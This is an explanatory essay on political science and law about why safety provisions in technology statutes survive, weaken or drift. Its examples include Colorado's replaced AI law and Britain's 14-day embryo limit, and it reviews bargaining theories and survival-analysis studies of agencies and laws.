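# How long technology safety laws last once interest groups bargain over them

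## What it means for a safety provision to last

A safety provision is a single duty, limit or power that a statute on a risky technology includes to prevent harm, such as a testing requirement, a ban on one kind of experiment or an inspector's right to ground an aircraft. Experts often write the first version. Legislators and interest groups then bargain over it, first when the law passes and again whenever somebody reopens it. Some provisions survive this bargaining for decades, and others never bind anyone.

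In 2024 Colorado enacted a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its central provision required the companies that build and use these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, a few weeks before the start date, so the 2024 law will never take effect, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. By contrast, the limit on embryo research in Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* has lasted. Laboratories may not keep a human embryo once the primitive streak appears (a band of cells that marks the start of the body's axis), or past 14 days if that comes sooner. Parliament amended the Act in 2008, but 14 days is still the maximum, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human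 embryo research*.

### From expert draft to statute

The first draft of a safety provision tends to come from people who know the hazard, such as a commission of inquiry, an agency, or the staff of a legislative committee. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984. Experts probably have more say at this stage than at any later one, but only legislators can turn the draft into a bill.

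In the US Congress, the committee chair decides which bills get attention, and most get none. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a committee may first hold hearings, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups argue over a bill's strengths and weaknesses. It then holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments. An amendment can replace the entire text, so a careful expert draft may leave the committee with almost none of its original wording.

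Bargaining power shifts again on the floor. In the House, majority leaders decide which amendments members may offer, and often allow none. In the Senate, most bills need three-fifths of the members, usually 60 votes, to reach a final vote, and a single senator can delay a bill by refusing consent. A minority that could never defeat a safety provision outright can therefore demand changes to it in exchange for letting the bill through. The two chambers must also pass the same text, which they agree on by trading amendments or by sending a few members to a conference committee (Rybicki 2021, *Conference Committee and Related Procedures*). A provision that appears in only one chamber's version is an obvious concession at this stage.

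The president or governor then signs the bill. Congress rarely overrides a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president's objections tend to shape the text well before the bill is sent for signature. Bargaining can also continue after the signing. Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI law in 2024 with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

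The legislators and interest groups whose agreement gets a law passed make up its enacting coalition. They usually bargain over a provision's scope, the threshold at which a duty begins, the deadline, the penalty, or who enforces it, and seldom over whether the provision exists. Colorado's 2026 replacement has settlements on all of these. Its duties apply only to systems that materially influence a decision, and they begin in January 2027. Some entities are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. Such terms determine how many companies have to do anything and what happens to those that don't.

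### Rulemaking and later amendment

Statutes often leave the details to an agency, which writes binding rules. A provision that tells an agency to set a standard puts no duty on any company until the agency acts, and interest groups know this. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) examined more than 633,000 US lobbying reports and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills from 1998 to 2012 took place after Congress had passed them. It argues that firms lobby at this stage over whatever the bill left vague, including firms that had let larger companies and trade associations pay for the earlier lobbying.

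Much of this bargaining happens out of public view. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2014) studied off-the-record conversations between lobbyists and regulators before an agency publishes a proposal, when lobbies can still shape its content or keep an item off the agenda. The political scientist Alex Acs and the law professor Cary Coglianese looked at 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. Where business lobbying was one standard deviation higher, agencies proposed 25 percent fewer rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. Agencies were also nearly certain to withdraw a proposal when the businesses that opposed it had spent heavily on lobbying them beforehand. These are correlations, but firms have the most reason to lobby an agency that is about to regulate them. That alone would link more lobbying to more rules, so the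 finding of fewer rules is harder to dismiss than most correlations of its kind.

After that, any later legislature can reopen the provision. Three legal devices decide a good deal about how easily it can.

A must-pass bill is a budget, defense or renewal bill that legislators cannot let fail, and to which they can attach unrelated changes, known as riders. The standard example is the annual US defense authorization, which *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) found Congress had passed 59 years in a row. Of the 18 omnibus spending acts for fiscal years 2012 to 2024, 11 included legislation unrelated to that year's spending, often extensions or amendments of existing programs, according to Aherne's *Omnibus Appropriations*. A rider can change a safety provision without a separate vote on that change. Supporters of a provision can also use riders to pass or repair it.

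A sunset clause sets a date on which a section, or a whole law, expires unless the legislature renews it. It shifts the burden of assembling a majority from opponents who want to remove a provision to defenders who want to keep it. Because the date is known in advance, everyone else has time to prepare a list of demands.

Pre-emption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The US Clean Water Act sets a floor, meaning that states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Many states have adopted stricter standards, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group. A ceiling bars stricter standards as well, so it can make a state safety provision unenforceable even though the text stays in the state code.

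### What can happen to a provision

Once a provision is law it can meet one of seven fates, or several in succession.

- Intact: the text stands and officials apply it as written. Britain's 14-day limit for human embryos is an example.
- Delayed: the start date moves. Colorado pushed its 2024 law from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.
- Diluted: an amendment keeps the provision but narrows its scope, duties or penalties, as when a legislature retains a testing duty and exempts small manufacturers.
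- Repealed: the legislature removes it, as Colorado removed its duty of reasonable care.
- Drifted: the text stays the same while the world moves on, and the effect changes. Congress does not index the US minimum wage to inflation, so it buys less every year that Congress leaves it alone.
- Converted: officials or courts turn an unchanged law to a different use or strength. Corporations persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress had aimed at business trusts, against labor unions.
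- Strengthened: an amendment widens or toughens the provision. In 2008 Parliament brought embryos that mix human and animal material under the same 14 days.

Drift and conversion need more explanation than the other fates of a provision, because neither changes the text of the law. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the minimum wage as its textbook example of drift and the Sherman Act as its textbook example of conversion.

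Both ideas come out of research on the welfare state. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, set out to explain why most US social programs protected people from less and less of the risk they faced, even though the programs had survived decades of attack with their rules largely unchanged. He defines drift as a change in a policy's operation or effect without any significant change in its structure. His main example is ERISA, a 1974 pension law with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. They then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was easy, and the states could do little as the number of uninsured people grew.

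Conversion, a term Hacker took from the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, is the redirection of existing institutions to new purposes. It requires someone with authority, such as a judge, an agency head or an employer with discretion, to use the rules differently, whereas drift requires only that nobody updates them. An agency that starts to read an old duty more leniently is converting it. If the agency's reading stays the same but its inspectors no longer keep pace with the number of factories, the result is drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020) classify shrinking inspection capacity this way in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*.

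Scholars disagree somewhat over whether drift has to be deliberate. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen say it occurs when policies are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. Galvin and Hacker say it can also occur without active blocking, when supporters lack the votes for an update or legislators have other priorities. The wider definition suits technology law better, because a new product can fall outside an old safety duty long before any lobby notices there is something to block.

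The kind of change a provision undergoes seems to depend on two conditions that Hacker identified. The first is how easily people can bend the policy from within, which depends on how much discretion it allows and how strong its supporters are. The second is how strongly the political system favors the status quo.

| | Policy hard to bend from within | Policy easy to bend from within |
|---|---|---|
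| Formal change is hard | Drift | Conversion |
| Formal change is easy | Layering: legislators add a new policy on top of the old one | Revision: legislators openly reform, replace or repeal it |

Congress, with its 60-vote threshold, sits mostly in the upper row, so federal safety provisions are likely to weaken quietly more often than they are openly repealed. Colorado's legislature looks more like the lower row, at least once the parties have a deal. Its replacement bill went from introduction to signature in 13 days, though consumer and industry groups had been negotiating for years, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Hacker built the scheme on pensions and health insurance, where conditions change over decades. Technologies change faster, so drift should set in sooner. For instance, a safety duty that begins at a fixed amount of computing power covers a different set of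 AI companies each time chips improve.

### What counts as survival

A statute can outlast the safety provisions inside it. Colorado still has an AI law in the same part of its code, but the new version drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments and keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A count of surviving statutes would include Colorado's even though its duty of care is gone. Such a count would also miss drift, in which the law stays unamended but the hazard changes so that the law no longer covers it.

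Repeal can matter less than it seems to, because a provision may already be unenforceable. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that on April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law, after the AI company xAI challenged it on constitutional grounds and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Legislators introduced the replacement bill four days later, so the state already couldn't enforce the duty of care when they repealed it. Court orders and repeals are public and give a provision's supporters something to fight, but a gradual loss of inspectors gives them very little. Galvin and Hacker observe that voters rarely drive the politics of drift, partly because campaigners would have to persuade them of what an update that never happened would have achieved.

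A safety provision has survived if its duty is in force, somebody enforces it, and it still covers the hazard it was written for. A delayed provision does not meet this standard until its start date, and a provision blocked by a court does not meet it while the order lasts. Dilution is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the original hazard the narrower text still covers. Conversion can weaken a provision, but it can also strengthen one, since a court or an agency may read an old duty more strictly than its drafters expected.

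Whether a duty is in force is usually easy to establish from the statute and any court orders. Enforcement is harder to establish because it requires examining inspections, penalties and budgets. Whether the duty covers the hazard is the hardest to judge. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, argue that a claim of drift requires strong evidence, and that a researcher has to compare outcomes, check whether later reforms repaired the damage, and specify the period under study. A provision that seems to have drifted after ten years may look sound after twenty if the legislature has updated the law in the meantime.

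Survival does not measure a provision's merit. The wording of Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has hardly changed since Parliament adopted it in 1990, so the limit has survived by the standard above. But it now prevents experiments that were barely possible then. The HFEA, which licenses this research, has recommended that Parliament extend the limit because researchers are increasingly able to sustain embryos for longer.

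## Why legislative bargains hold or come undone

No legislature can bind the next one. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a group that spent years winning a safety provision has no such remedy when a later legislature repeals it. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, points out that politicians' promises are not legally binding, so people have reason to believe only those that politicians will later want to keep. Many bargains last anyway, and scholars have credited legislative procedure and the courts, the design of agencies, the investments people make once a law has passed, and the balance between the groups a law burdens and those it benefits.

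### The price of a law that lasts

In the economic account, set out in Landes and Posner's *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), legislators sell legislation to the highest-bidding group in return for campaign contributions, votes, promises of future favors and sometimes bribes. A group will pay more for a law that lasts, because it benefits for longer.

Suppose a rule gives a group a benefit worth $100 million at the end of each year, and the group discounts future money at 5 percent a year. The rule's present value over n years is $100 million × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) / 0.05, or about $433 million over 5 years and $1,537 million over 30. A 30-year rule lasts six times as long as a 5-year rule but is worth only about three and a half times as much, because later benefits are discounted more heavily.

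A rule that is certain to last forever would be worth $2,000 million to this group, but the value falls to $950 million if the rule has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, and to $600 million if the chance is 10 percent. The group could therefore sensibly spend up to $350 million to cut the yearly risk from 10 to 5 percent. Landes and Posner did a similar calculation for the risk that judges nullify a law. With interest at 10 percent and a 20 percent chance of nullification in each period, a law meant to last ten periods or more was still worth 2.8 to 2.9 times as much as a law lasting one period.

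Legislators gain from making their own laws hard to undo. Two chambers, committees and filibusters slow repeal as much as enactment. Independent judges also protect these laws. In Landes and Posner's example, the dairy industry obtains a tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine producers offer Congress more to remove it. Repeal would be slow, but if judges followed the wishes of the current Congress, they could decline to enforce the tax. Judges who follow the original understanding of the law would continue to enforce it.

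On this account, a law that needs a large budget every year is a bad bargain for its supporters, because they must win the funding again each time. A constitutional amendment protected Prohibition, but it needed a huge enforcement effort that later Congresses wouldn't pay for, and the country repealed it in 1933 after 13 years. A safety duty that companies carry out at their own expense should therefore outlast one that depends on publicly funded inspectors.

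The main objection is that most people whom a safety provision protects never bid for it, while the companies that bear its cost have a strong reason to fight it. A rule that costs them $100 million a year for 30 years could justify spending up to $1,537 million in present value to stop it. A more durable law therefore raises the stakes for both sides. Landes and Posner accept that obstacles to legislating make a law more expensive to pass, but they expect the gain in the law's value to be larger.

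Their confidence in judges is also open to question. They count 97 Acts of Congress that the Supreme Court struck down in whole or part between 1789 and 1972, about one per Congress, but they call this a crude test, and judges can also change a bargain without striking down a law. In the 1970s, courts read the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep clean air from getting significantly worse. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, argue that the legislators who had passed the 1970 amendments did not anticipate this reading and could not get their original policy back. This reading made the law stricter, so judicial independence can help a safety provision even when it changes the original bargain.

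### Agency design as insurance

McCubbins and colleagues were mainly interested in agencies, which can also depart from what legislators agreed. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift. Their main contribution, which builds on their 1987 article, is to show why correcting an agency afterwards often fails.

A simplified version of their argument runs as follows. The House wants a 40 percent cut in a pollutant, the Senate 60 percent and the president 80 percent, and without a law there would be no cut at all. They settle on 55 percent. The agency then orders 70 percent. The president likes this better than the original deal and will veto any bill that restores it. In fact the agency is safe anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, because every change from there makes the House or the president worse off. If it overshoots to 90 percent, all three want a correction, but the president will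 reject anything below 70, so the deal at 55 is still lost. (The example ignores veto overrides.)

Legislators who foresee this will try to constrain the agency before it acts. Notice periods, hearings and written records slow the agency down and warn the groups that backed the law, who can alert legislators before a new policy gains defenders. Legislators can also decide who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, but when McCubbins and colleagues wrote, regulators had to show that an industrial chemical was dangerous to keep it off the market. A lack of evidence therefore blocked a drug but not a chemical. McCubbins and colleagues call such choices stacking the deck in favor of the groups the coalition meant to help. They expect a policy to last as long as those groups use their procedural rights. If the groups disappear or change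 their minds, the policy will change too, and legislators will have little reason to care.

Procedures of this kind do little to stop a new majority. In a comment that the *Virginia Law Review* printed with the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle raised the problem of coalitional drift, in which later legislators no longer want what the enacting coalition agreed to. MacDonald and McGrath explain in *A Race for the Regs* (2019) that a new majority can amend the law or, perhaps more easily, use hearings and budgets to steer the agency. Any tools the enacting coalition keeps for disciplining a wayward agency will pass to whoever wins the next election, but insulating the agency reduces the coalition's own influence as well as its successors'.

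One drawback of insulating a safety provision from legislators is that the agency may do too little. The EPA once insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, an example that Gersen (2011) uses in *Designing Agencies* to question the common assumption that agencies always want more power. Shepsle objects that voters choose legislators to have some influence over policy, so putting policy out of legislators' reach weakens the legitimacy of representative government. He would rather set ambitious people against each other. In his parable, an aging farmer is tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs but needs the help of his eldest son, who expects to inherit it. A safety law could copy this by requiring the consent of officials who will probably still be in office when an accident happens.

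Another way around the trade-off is to get rules written quickly. MacDonald and McGrath found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines for agency rules when one party controls both chambers and the presidency. Agencies also finish rules faster in those periods, and faster still when they have a deadline. Their data cover laws from 1995 to 2014 and rules from 1997 to 2014. This fits the idea that a majority tries to lock in its policies before it loses power, though their evidence is more about how quickly agencies wrote the rules than how long the rules lasted.

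Terry Moe, a political scientist, took a much bleaker view in a 1989 essay on bureaucratic structure. This account relies on graduate students' notes on the essay, Wikisum's *Moe*. Moe's central claim is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." A group that wins a new agency usually has to compromise with the groups that lost, and the losers want an agency that works badly. They ask for procedures that let them appeal and delay, political appointees they can pressure, and formal assessments of each decision's consequences. The winners, fearing that their opponents will one day run the agency, also burden it with rigid rules that they would never choose on technical grounds. Presidents then add controls of their own. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, Moe found awkward requirements that labor had insisted on and a fragmented structure that business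 had obtained.

Moe's account and that of McCubbins and colleagues partly describe the same procedures. A hearing requirement can warn a safety group that an agency is about to relax a standard, but it can also let a manufacturer hold up a new standard for years. Who asked for a procedure is some evidence of its purpose, but its effect is probably better judged by who uses it later. Moe's account explains failure so readily that it has trouble explaining agencies that work. It also attributes to political bargaining some procedures that courts imposed to protect individual rights, which McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge as a major source of delay. But Moe thought that the choices made when an agency is founded usually last longer and matter more than later ones. If so, a concession on the agency's structure at enactment may do more damage than a visible cut in penalties.

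Binding an agency tightly also makes it harder to keep a law suited to a hazard that changes quickly. The political scientists Callander and Krehbiel modeled policymaking when the effects of a fixed law change over time. In their model, a legislature that needs a supermajority can offset much of this drift by delegating to an agency with real autonomy, which can adjust when legislators can't. Delegation rarely offsets all of the drift, because the winning coalition uses its control of the agenda to extract concessions from the losers. Giving an agency more freedom therefore makes it more likely to keep a safety duty matched to the hazard, but less likely to preserve the original deal.

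### How laws create supporters and opponents

A law also creates supporters or opponents who then affect its survival, a process called policy feedback. Eric Patashnik, a Brown University political scientist who wrote *Reforms at Risk* (2008), discussed this in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He argued that reforms last when they build a coalition with a stake in them, when companies or consumers make investments that are hard to reverse, and when they divide or weaken their opponents. A later government may still dislike the reform, but by then it is difficult to undo.

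Some parts of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the main US health insurance reform of recent decades, lasted longer than others. After losing the vote, opponents fought the Act in state legislatures and the courts. The Act survived, but Congress removed several provisions that its designers thought essential, including a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to restrain Medicare's costs. The ban on charging people more for existing illnesses was popular from the start and lasted. Patashnik adds that timing hurt the Act early on, since some visible costs came at once and several main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

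Safety provisions may win lasting support from companies more easily than from the people they protect. Patashnik says it is much harder to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease than around a pension check. Few people know that a safety rule saved them. But a manufacturer that has built a test laboratory and redesigned its product has already paid much of the cost of compliance, and repeal would mostly help rivals that have not. Companies that sell safety equipment or inspections also benefit directly from keeping the rule. This suggests that a provision is weakest between enactment and compliance, when companies can still avoid the expense by getting it changed.

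Feedback may explain too much, since an analyst can usually find a group that came to depend on a law that lasted or a group angered by one that fell. Patashnik responds that some warning signs are visible beforehand. He and Kent Weaver, of Georgetown University, argue that a policy is likely to run into trouble when it spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large, early losses on particular groups. This claim can be tested, and unfortunately many safety provisions fit the description. Patashnik also gives little weight to polls taken when a law passes and much more to the groups that organize around it afterwards.

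Even a law that nobody amends produces political feedback once it has drifted, meaning that it no longer does what its drafters intended. Galvin and Hacker look mainly at the groups that lose from drift. Groups that grew up around the original law lose resources and must adapt, while new groups form around the people the law now fails. The old and new groups often quarrel over strategy. Since opponents can block an update to the law, both turn to state governments, courts or agencies instead. These workarounds have to fit around the old law, and they tend to leave uneven protection and conflicting rules. Drift is also slow, so the people it harms may notice it only after the groups that benefit have become hard to dislodge.

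Drift can eventually hurt the groups that benefited from it. Conflicting rules, new rivals and the risk of losing influence over any eventual reform may persuade some of them that updating the law is better. Galvin and Hacker traced four cases of drift in US policy. Health care and welfare ended in major legislation, while labor law and disability insurance remained in stalemate. They chose cases in which drift was substantial, so the even split doesn't show how often drift ends in reform. Still, a weakened provision may get another chance, although Galvin and Hacker stress that this usually depends on a crisis or an election outside anyone's control.

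### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The most pessimistic prediction for safety provisions is based on how their costs and benefits are spread. Suppose that each year a rule costs five companies $20 million each and gives 300 million people a benefit worth $1 each. The rule is worth three times what it costs, but each company will hire lobbyists to fight it, and hardly anyone will write a letter to defend a $1 benefit. Each beneficiary can also leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

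The economist George Stigler concluded in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. On this view, safety provisions last when established companies find them useful, for instance because they burden new competitors more. Air pollution law provides some support for this. McCubbins and colleagues treat the advantage given to existing plants over new ones as one of the two main issues in that law, alongside how strict the rules should be.

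James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought Stigler had described only one case. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stigler's conclusion fits best when a few people benefit and many bear the costs. Most safety rules benefit many people and impose costs on a few, and Wilson observed that legislatures sometimes pass them anyway, usually because a skilled advocate uses a scandal or disaster to rouse the public. A disaster also leaves a small group of bereaved families with a great deal at stake, who can organize much as an industry does.

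Public attention after a disaster helps explain why safety laws pass, but it is less useful for explaining why they last. That attention fades within months or a few years, while the industry pays to comply every year. The public is likely to keep its advantage over the industry only if the disaster leaves behind an organization with staff, money and a reason to read amendments, such as a victims' association, a union or a consumer group. Even then, its members must keep watching rulemaking and budget bills, which most of the public never follows. A second disaster can revive a weakened provision, but relying on one means accepting more harm.

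### What each theory predicts for a safety provision

| Theory | A safety provision should last if | It would count against the theory if |
|---|---|---|
| Price of durability | Repeal is difficult and enforcement needs little yearly funding | Provisions that depend on annual budgets lasted as well as others |
| Procedures that protect the deal | The groups that won it have procedural rights and keep using them | Provisions stayed strong after those groups withdrew |
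| Coalitional drift | The agency finished its rules before power changed hands, and later majorities have few ways to steer it | Changes of majority made no difference |
| Agencies designed to fail | Opponents had little influence over the agency's structure | Agencies that opponents helped design enforced equally well |
| Policy feedback | Companies have made investments that repeal would waste, or supporters can see the benefit early | Provisions fell as often after companies had complied as before |
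| Concentrated costs | Established companies gain from it, or an organized safety group keeps watch | Costly provisions regularly lasted without either |

The theories' predictions overlap, so a single surviving provision rarely shows which theory is right. Cases where the predictions differ are more informative. One such case would be a rule requiring a safety device that every manufacturer has already installed, after the rule's original champions have disbanded. Patashnik's account implies that the rule will probably stay, because manufacturers have already spent the money. McCubbins and colleagues would expect it to weaken, since nobody is left to use the procedures that protect it. Stigler's prediction would depend on whether the rule makes it harder for new firms to compete. If the legislative majority changed in the same year, the case would also test coalitional drift, provided that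 the new majority wanted something different.

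## What survival statistics show about laws and programs

The history of a single provision is rarely enough to tell which of these theories is right, but researchers have also followed hundreds or thousands of laws, agencies and programs at once. Their results help show how much a change of majority endangers what earlier majorities created, and whether a policy becomes more likely to survive as it gets older.

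### How survival analysis works

Political scientists study how long laws and government bodies last using survival analysis, the method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness. They count a repeal, an amendment or a closure as a death. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a law or program changes or ends in a given year if it has survived until then.

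Small yearly risks compound. If 5 percent of the remaining laws fall each year, about 90 percent survive two years (0.95 × 0.95) and about 60 percent survive ten (0.95¹⁰). When the yearly risk, or hazard (h), changes with a law's age, the share surviving after n years is the product of the yearly survival rates, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

Researchers rarely see every law or program end, so survival analysis counts each one only in the years when someone could observe it. Suppose researchers follow 100 programs and ten end in the first year. Another 40 are so new that their data stop there, and five of the remaining 50 end in the second year. The survival rate is 90 percent in each year, so the two-year rate is 81 percent. Counting 15 endings among all 100 programs would give 85 percent, which is too high because nobody observed the 40 new programs in their second year. Leaving those 40 out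 would give 75 percent, which is too low because they did survive their first year.

Many researchers use the Cox model to find out which conditions raise the risk. It compares agencies or laws of the same age and estimates how much a condition, such as a hostile president, multiplies the hazard. This multiplier, called the hazard ratio, is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the model's coefficient. A coefficient of 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.7, so the condition raises the yearly risk by roughly 70 percent. A negative coefficient gives a ratio below 1, which means the condition lowers the risk.

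All of these figures depend heavily on what the researcher counts as a death.

### Agencies end more often than their reputation suggests

In the best-known early count, published in 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 US agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 had ended by 1973, or about 6 percent. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) explains why this figure is too low. Kaufman's lists leave out every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so they favor durable agencies. Dividing by 421 understates the risk further, because the agencies on the 1973 list still existed that year, so all 27 that ended must have come from the 1923 list. Kaufman also covered only executive departments, which may protect their agencies better than independent commissions can protect themselves.

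Lewis used the federal government's manual, which lists the agencies closed since 1933. Of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59 percent, although the article prints 62) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis observed the agencies for 6,550 agency-years in total, so an average of about 3.8 percent ended each year. The table shows what share of a group of agencies would survive if that rate stayed constant, with a lower and a higher rate for comparison.

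| Yearly rate | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 3.8% (Lewis's agencies) | 68% | 46% | 14% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | under 1% |

The 50-year column is a rough guide, because the hazard changes with an agency's age.

Lewis's definition of an ending is broad, however, covering both agencies that disappeared along with all their functions and agencies whose name, location and functions changed while some of the staff and work carried on. In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The 59 percent therefore measures how often organizations lost their identity, which happens far more often than the government gives up a responsibility.

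Politics accounts for much of the risk. In Lewis's Cox model, an agency's hazard of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House, since a divided government is more likely to contain a defender of the agency. Lewis put the combined increase at 236 percent when control passed entirely from one party to the other, which made agencies about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years. Wars had a large effect too, because Congress has usually let presidents reorganize the government to fight them.

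Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those that a president or department created by executive action. Lewis argues that an agency's structure gives little protection if a new majority can close the agency, which challenges theories of agency design that assume the structure will outlast the people who chose it. He suggests that specific statutory language, procedures or budget devices may work better. On this evidence, a safety duty that Congress spells out in the statute can outlive the agency that first enforced it, but it still needs a successor willing to enforce it.

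The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because it gathers loyal clients. Theories of agency design imply the reverse, that an agency should be safest just after its creation and lose protection as its coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested both ideas on the agencies in Lewis's data. Over an agency's first 50 years, the hazard of termination rose until about year five and then fell.

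Their explanation is that politicians wait to learn about an agency before closing it, because closure is expensive and practically irreversible. Creating an agency is also risky, since it may bungle its job or depart from legislators' wishes. Agencies rarely make the news, and usually only when something has gone wrong, so politicians have few events to learn from. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its regulatory work among other bodies. Because closing an agency costs money at first, the explanation also implies that closures should be less common when deficits are high. The data show this pattern, although politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money.

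The five-year peak is relevant to anyone setting up a safety regulator. An accident in the regulator's first years can bring public support for the duty it enforces, but opponents can also cite the accident as proof that the agency has failed. The agency may also face its first hostile majority around then. But the peak comes from data on agencies of every kind, and a regulator whose failures show up only after decades, as with slow-acting chemicals, could well have a later one.

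### Programs also change and end often

Programs are smaller than agencies and show more about what the government does. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003 and recorded restructuring separately from termination. Both were common, contrary to the usual view that federal programs last forever. The programs' budgets also changed significantly.

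Their main result supports the theory of coalitional drift. A Congress was most likely to kill, restructure or cut a program when its partisan makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created it. Lewis's results for agencies are similar. But unlike many safety duties, programs and agencies need public money every year.

### When later majorities reopen a law

Laws need separate study because Congress can amend a law without changing the agency or the budget. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why some significant US laws keep their original form while Congress strengthens or weakens others soon after passage. Laws passed by diverse coalitions, such as those that form under divided government or when the House and Senate disagree, were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. Later political conditions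 and court decisions also affected the chance of amendment.

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, review the US research and report that laws passed under unified government are more stable than those passed under divided government, but only for the first few years. After that, they are more likely to be modified. The early advantage counts against the common advice to win support from both parties so that a law will last. A unified majority can write what it wants and protect it, while a broad coalition may have to accept vague or contradictory terms that its members later want to fix. One plausible reason for the later reversal is that a law identified with one party becomes a target when the other party takes over.

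Outright repeal follows a more partisan pattern. The article *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead modeled how long laws lasted before repeal, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). The strongest predictors of repeal were a majority party whose members held similar views and a long period in the minority beforehand, and each strengthened the effect of the other. When Republicans took Congress in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation rise in the party's cohesion raised the predicted probability of repeal by 208 percent. Cohesion made no difference when the majority had already held both chambers for the past decade, presumably because it had less to undo.

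Repeals were also less likely when the House and Senate were further apart. Maltzman and Shipan found that disagreement between the chambers makes laws less durable, but they measured disagreement at enactment. A gap at that point can leave a law with compromises that somebody later wants to amend, while a gap in a later Congress makes it harder to agree on repeal. Tax laws and wartime laws were the most likely to be repealed. Neither group has much to do with safety, so repeal may be a smaller threat to a safety statute than partisan conflict suggests.

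Agency rules are easier to remove than statutes. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress and a new president overturn rules issued in roughly the last 60 legislative days of the previous administration, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. Congress had done this only once before 2017. It then overturned 16 Obama-era rules in 2017 and 2018, and later three from the first Trump administration. In 2025, 16 of the new Congress's first 31 laws overturned Biden-era rules, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Half of 2025’s public laws are Biden rule killers*. The institute favors deregulation, but its count is simple to check. A statutory duty that depends on a rule issued late in an administration is therefore much easier to undo than the statute itself. This gives majorities another reason to set early rulemaking deadlines, as they already tend to do under unified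 government.

European evidence on whether changes of majority lead to revisions of law is mixed. Borghetto and Mäder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, traced the revisions of 158 major EU acts between 1958 and 2003 and found major revisions more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted. *Measuring and explaining regulatory reform in the EU*, which covers 169 regulations, directives and decisions in eight sectors from 1984 to 2012, found no systematic link between reform and the ideology of the EU's legislative bodies. Reform depended instead on the number of member states and the number of winning coalitions in the Council, meaning combinations of governments with enough votes to pass a law. The studies measure political change differently, so both may be right. The second is more useful here because it covers regulation specifically, and it suggests that voting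 rules affect how often legislators rework regulation, whatever their ideology.

Brenner and Fazekas carried out one of the few studies of a practice that legislators could adopt, the impact assessment. This is a formal estimate, usually made with experts and affected groups, of what a proposed law will cost and achieve. Brenner and Fazekas tracked more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. Laws with an assessment were later modified fewer times than laws without one, and the predicted difference was greatest when both the seats in parliament and the ideology of the government had changed.

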